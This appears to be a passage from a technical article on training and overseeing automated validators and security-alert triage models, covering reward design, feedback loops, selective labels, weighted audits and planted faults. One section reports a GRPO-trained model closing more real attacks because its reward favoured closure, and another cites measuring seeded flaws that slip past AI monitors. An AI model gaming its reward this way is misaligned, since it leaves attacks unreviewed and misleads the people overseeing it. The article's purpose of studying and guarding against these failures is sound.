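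The workload can vary even when the threshold is fixed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested security systems in simulated company networks with a budget of ten false positives a day. With thresholds chosen in advance on three networks, the better systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false positives a day on seven others, but each exceeded ten a day on two to four of those seven.

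### A reward can set the threshold too

Canale also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether a security alert was harmless and could be closed. The labels came from the simulator, which records every attack it stages, so the model had no careless reviewers to imitate. Attacks weren't rare either, since 57% of the alerts gathered for training concerned an attack.

The first stage was supervised training, in which the model learned from correct answers. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produced eight answers for each alert, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Canale left ten attack types out of the training data, then tested the models on 83 alerts from four of those types, 170 alerts from familiar attacks and 159 false positives.

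| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Unfamiliar attacks closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 13.5–33.5% | 43.4–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |

All six GRPO runs closed more real attacks than the model they started from, while a second supervised pass closed far fewer. GRPO would have looked like an improvement if judged only by its closure rate for false positives.

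The reward may explain this. Closing a false positive earned 1 point and sending it for review earned 0, while closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it for review earned 0.5. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 40%. At the 50-to-1 cost ratio used above, it should do so only when p is below 1.96%, which would require a penalty of about 50 points for closing an attack.

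Canale tried a penalty of 5, which lowers the break-even point to 15%. Closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 67% to 70% in the other. One reason for the inconsistent result is that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers. If a group contains seven reviews and one closure, the closure gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is 1 or 5.

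The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the trained models reported 90% confidence in every answer and Canale could not tell what probabilities their decisions reflected. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 alerts in each run affected training. The test was also narrow, because 56 of the 83 unfamiliar alerts came from a single attack type. When Canale trained on all attack types, GRPO reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, though in only one run. GRPO may move a model towards the closure rate that the reward favours, whether the model starts above or below it.

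*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports a related failure on an imbalanced text task. A model trained using GRPO without class-balanced batches predicted the majority class too often, and its performance collapsed. Balancing the batches helped, but Canale's data already had plenty of attacks. Anyone training a validator this way should calculate the fault probability below which the reward favours approval, then test several training runs on kinds of fault that were absent from the training data.

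## Running the validator without recycling its own approvals

A validator in use adds its own approvals to the log that it will later learn from. Suppose it approves another change that removes the check against double charging. At the next retraining, that approval becomes a label, although nobody has read the change, even carelessly. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this a data feedback loop, in which a model's outputs enter later training sets and influence later models.

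### Two rounds of retraining

The example log shows how the loop can develop, given some simplifying assumptions. Suppose its 500 faults fall into 100 kinds, with five of each, and every later batch of 10,000 items has the same mix. The validator recognises each kind perfectly. It sends an item to reviewers if its training log contains at least one rejected fault of that kind, and approves everything else without review. Reviewers still catch 13.6% of the faults they see. Each new validator trains only on the latest log, and false alarms are left out.

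Reviewers have a 48% chance of missing all five faults of a given kind, so the original log contains rejections for only about 52 of the 100 kinds. Faults of the other 48 kinds no longer reach a reviewer. In the next round, reviewers again miss every example of nearly half the kinds they still see.

| | Original log | After first retraining | After second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of fault sent to reviewers | 100 | 52 | 27 |
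| Faulty items reviewers see | 500 | 259 | 134 |
| Faulty items rejected | 68 | 35 | 18 |
| Recorded fault rate | 0.68% | 0.35% | 0.18% |
| True fault rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Faulty items approved | 432 | 465 | 482 |

The recorded fault rate falls by almost three-quarters, which a manager could mistake for better work. Agreement would also look excellent, because every unseen approval matches the validator's decision. A real classifier would generalise between kinds and lose them more gradually. Keeping the original log in the training set would prevent the second drop, since the kinds that reviewers once rejected would stay in the data, but it would not bring back the 48 kinds they missed at the start.

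Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse this process in general. In each round of their model, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. The bias can then never drift from that of the original human labels by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

With 1,000 human labels for every 9,000 from the model, the limit is 10δ, and with equal numbers it is 2δ. A model that always picks the most likely label can have a large δ. If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos show nurses and the rest show doctors, the model labels them all as nurses. Similarly, a validator with a threshold of one half approves every change of a kind that reviewers rejected 14% of the time.

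The result assumes that people label a random selection of items, so reviews of only those the validator flags don't count towards m. It also measures drift from the human labels, not from the truth, so fresh decisions by the reviewers in the example log would keep a validator near their catch rate of 13.6%.

### Truth is known only for items that someone examined

Sophos keeps the alerts that AACT closes out of its training data, which prevents false labels but leaves no data about those alerts. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

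Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive examination. The detector that catches 450 of 500 faults also rejects 190 sound items. If careful reviewers examine only those 640 rejections, they find 450 faults and no misses, so the catch rate appears to be 100%. A detector that caught only 100 faults would get the same score. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes that checking only flagged records is nevertheless common.

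*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies two ways an algorithm can inherit the bias of earlier decisions. One is training it to predict the human decision, and the other is assuming that the outcome is zero for everyone the decision-maker did not select. A validator that learns from past approvals and then counts its own unchecked approvals as sound combines the two.

### Random checks, weighted by the chance of selection

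The remedy is to keep sending a random sample of approved items to careful reviewers. A team can sample risky items more often, but it must record each item's chance of selection, q, and count each fault found as 1/q faults. For example, if an item has a 5% chance of selection, a fault in it will be sampled one time in 20 on average and then count as 20 faults, so on average it counts once. The estimated number of faults is then unbiased, provided the reviewers recognise the faults they see.

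Suppose the detector approves 9,360 items, 50 of them faulty, and the team checks half of the payment changes but only 5% of the rest. On average, the checks would give these results.

| Approved items | Number | Chance of a check | Faults present | Faults found | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 1,000 | 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Everything else | 8,360 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 20 |

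Adding the 450 faults that the detector caught gives a total of 500, and so the correct catch rate of 90%. Without weights, the 16 faults found in 918 checks would suggest 163 faults among the approvals and a catch rate of 73%. More checks with the same chances of selection would not remove this error, as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves for audits that favour high-scoring items.

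*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that unbiased estimates can still be unstable when some items have a very small chance of selection. Here, the checks have a 36% chance of finding none of the 20 faults outside payment code, which would put the estimated catch rate at 94%. Finding three would put it at 83%. Pooling several months of results makes the estimate more stable. Items with no chance of selection are a worse problem, because no weight can make up for them.

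*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version at Pinterest. A small model scores borderline posts for low quality, and people review the high-scoring ones plus an audit sample of the rest. For each label, the system logs whether it came from ordinary review or an audit, and the post's probability of being audited. The model passes 42% of the borderline posts without routine review, up from 20% for its predecessor, and misses an estimated 13.2% of the low-quality ones. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias.

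They also tested ways to retrain the model over six months of past data, measuring each update on the following month. If the model passed the lower-scoring half of posts, it would miss 21.7% of the low-quality ones without retraining and 17.7% after retraining on representative random samples. Retraining on a mix of representative, uncertain and recent examples, with scores and a share of low-quality posts close to those of live traffic, reduced this to 13.3%.

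A model retrained on its own known errors missed 71.9% in the final month, while random scores would have missed about half. Gao and colleagues think the model overfitted to a distorted set of observed labels.

### Correcting for selection in Carbon Filter

Selection can also make problems look more common than they are. In *Carbon Filter*, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) built a system that removes false security alerts from analysts' queues. They tested it on alerts labelled by two teams of experts, who had mostly looked at suspicious ones, so the researchers duplicated alerts in proportion to how often they occur in practice.

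| Team | Malicious share before correction | Malicious share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Analysis Unit | 1.4% (32 of 2,250) | 0.15% (108 of 71,264) |
| Managed Detection and Response | 3.1% (88 of 2,822) | 1.2% (1,003 of 82,297) |

The correction greatly lowers the share of malicious alerts that analysts should expect in the queue. On the corrected Threat Analysis Unit data, the filter kept all 108 malicious alerts and 12,477 false ones, so about one in 117 of the alerts left in the queue was malicious. If it had kept the same share of false alerts in the uncorrected data, one in 13 would have been malicious.

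However, duplicating alerts adds no new evidence. The 108 malicious alerts are copies of 32, and even with no misses in those 32, the true miss rate could be about 9%. The correction also can't represent kinds of alert the experts never sampled.

### Recent decisions as inputs

Some systems respond to human decisions without waiting for retraining. AACT's inputs include the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the past one, seven and 30 days, and these figures are at most five minutes out of date. Turcotte and colleagues report that analysts usually decide within 1 to 16 minutes of an alert. AACT can therefore react in well under an hour, whether analysts are investigating a new attack or carelessly closing alerts.

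Suppose one kind of alert arrives five times an hour and analysts normally investigate half. If a careless eight-hour shift investigates none, the one-day investigation rate falls from 50% to 33% by the end of the shift, while the seven-day rate falls only to 48% and the 30-day rate to 49%. The number of alerts AACT would wrongly close depends on how much weight the classifier gives each period. Correcting the labels before the next retraining would be too late to prevent these closures.

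Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions on which several analysts agree. Neither would help much if a whole experienced shift was overloaded. A cautious alternative is to let recent rejections raise suspicion immediately, but let recent approvals lower it only after someone has re-reviewed a sample of them. The team should also be able to remove a bad shift's decisions from the counts.

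### Planting known faults to keep checkers alert

People do the random checks, and they see faults more rarely as the validator improves. In the example above, only 50 of the 9,360 approved items (0.5%) are faulty, so the low-prevalence effect is a serious concern.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on students who searched for a letter T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers added *probes*, extra trials that always contained a target and usually ended by showing the participant where it was. Detection in the ordinary trials improved in all four experiments, from 68% to 76% in one and from 69% to 74% in another, without a detectable rise in false alarms.

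The benefit was specific to the targets in the probes. When every probe contained the same letter, participants got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that probes drew participants' gaze towards shapes resembling the frequently probed letter but did not make them inspect more of the display. Without feedback, probes still helped, but only with the letter that appeared in most of them. A team whose planted errors are all missing payment checks should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing leaked passwords.

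Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result from simulated mammograms. They compared double screening, in which two people screened every image, with one person who screened half as many and spent the time saved on *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the simulated tumours were fuzzy discs, catch trials increased both hits and false alarms, and the false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%. Participants distinguished tumours from background no better than with double screening, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

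The two studies are compatible because Becker and colleagues tested probes against no intervention, while Chen and Howe tested catch trials against a second screener. A T is also unmistakable once seen, whereas the discs were easy to confuse with the background. Planted faults should therefore help most with defects that are clear once noticed, such as a deleted check. Both studies used small groups of mostly untrained people. Probes also made up a sixth to a quarter of the trials in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, a proportion that would add a lot of work to a real queue.

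Airports have used the idea for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, gives screeners feedback and records their performance. Becker and colleagues report that airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

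The team can also use planted faults to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted faults and their checks suggest there are 40 natural ones, the true number is probably nearer 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. If a detector flags 90% of faults but reviewers confirm only 13.6% of those, the two together stop only about 12%. The team must remove every planted fault before the item takes effect, and mark it in the log so that a missed one doesn't become an approval label.

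### Signs of trouble

*Rejections fall while incidents hold steady.* If the work had improved, incidents should fall too. To compare the two, the team should count each incident in the month its item was approved. A drop from 87 rejections to 60 in one month is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so the team should pause retraining and increase the random checks of approved items. If those checks show a lower catch rate, the team should restore the previous validator and re-review what the newer one approved.

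*The catch rate falls for one type of fault.* An average can hide this. If a validator catches 90% of planted faults in each of ten types and then drops to 70% on one type, the overall rate falls by only two points. With ten types, some will appear to decline by chance, so the team should repeat the test with new faults. If the decline is real, people should review every item where that type of fault could occur until a corrected validator passes.

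An automatic gate can stop some of these declines before release. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes one that blocks a retrained model if its F-measure falls on any critical class, or if it does worse on a fixed test set kept out of training. The F-measure is a risky choice here because it can rise while the validator catches fewer faults. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80% while precision rises from 70% to 90%, the F-measure rises from 0.79 to 0.85, and the validator would pass that check. It is safer to compare catch rates at the same false alarm rate, and to add newly discovered faults to the test set.

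If human checkers overrule the validator less and less, the validator may have improved, or the checkers may have stopped reviewing carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. About 30% of the detector's rejections are sound items, so careful checkers should overrule roughly that share. If they overrule only 5%, the team should test them with items the validator is known to get wrong. If they accept those verdicts too, they should make their own decision before seeing the validator's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, along with requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and managing workload so that people have time to think. Until the overrule rate recovers, the team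 should keep these checkers' decisions out of the training data.
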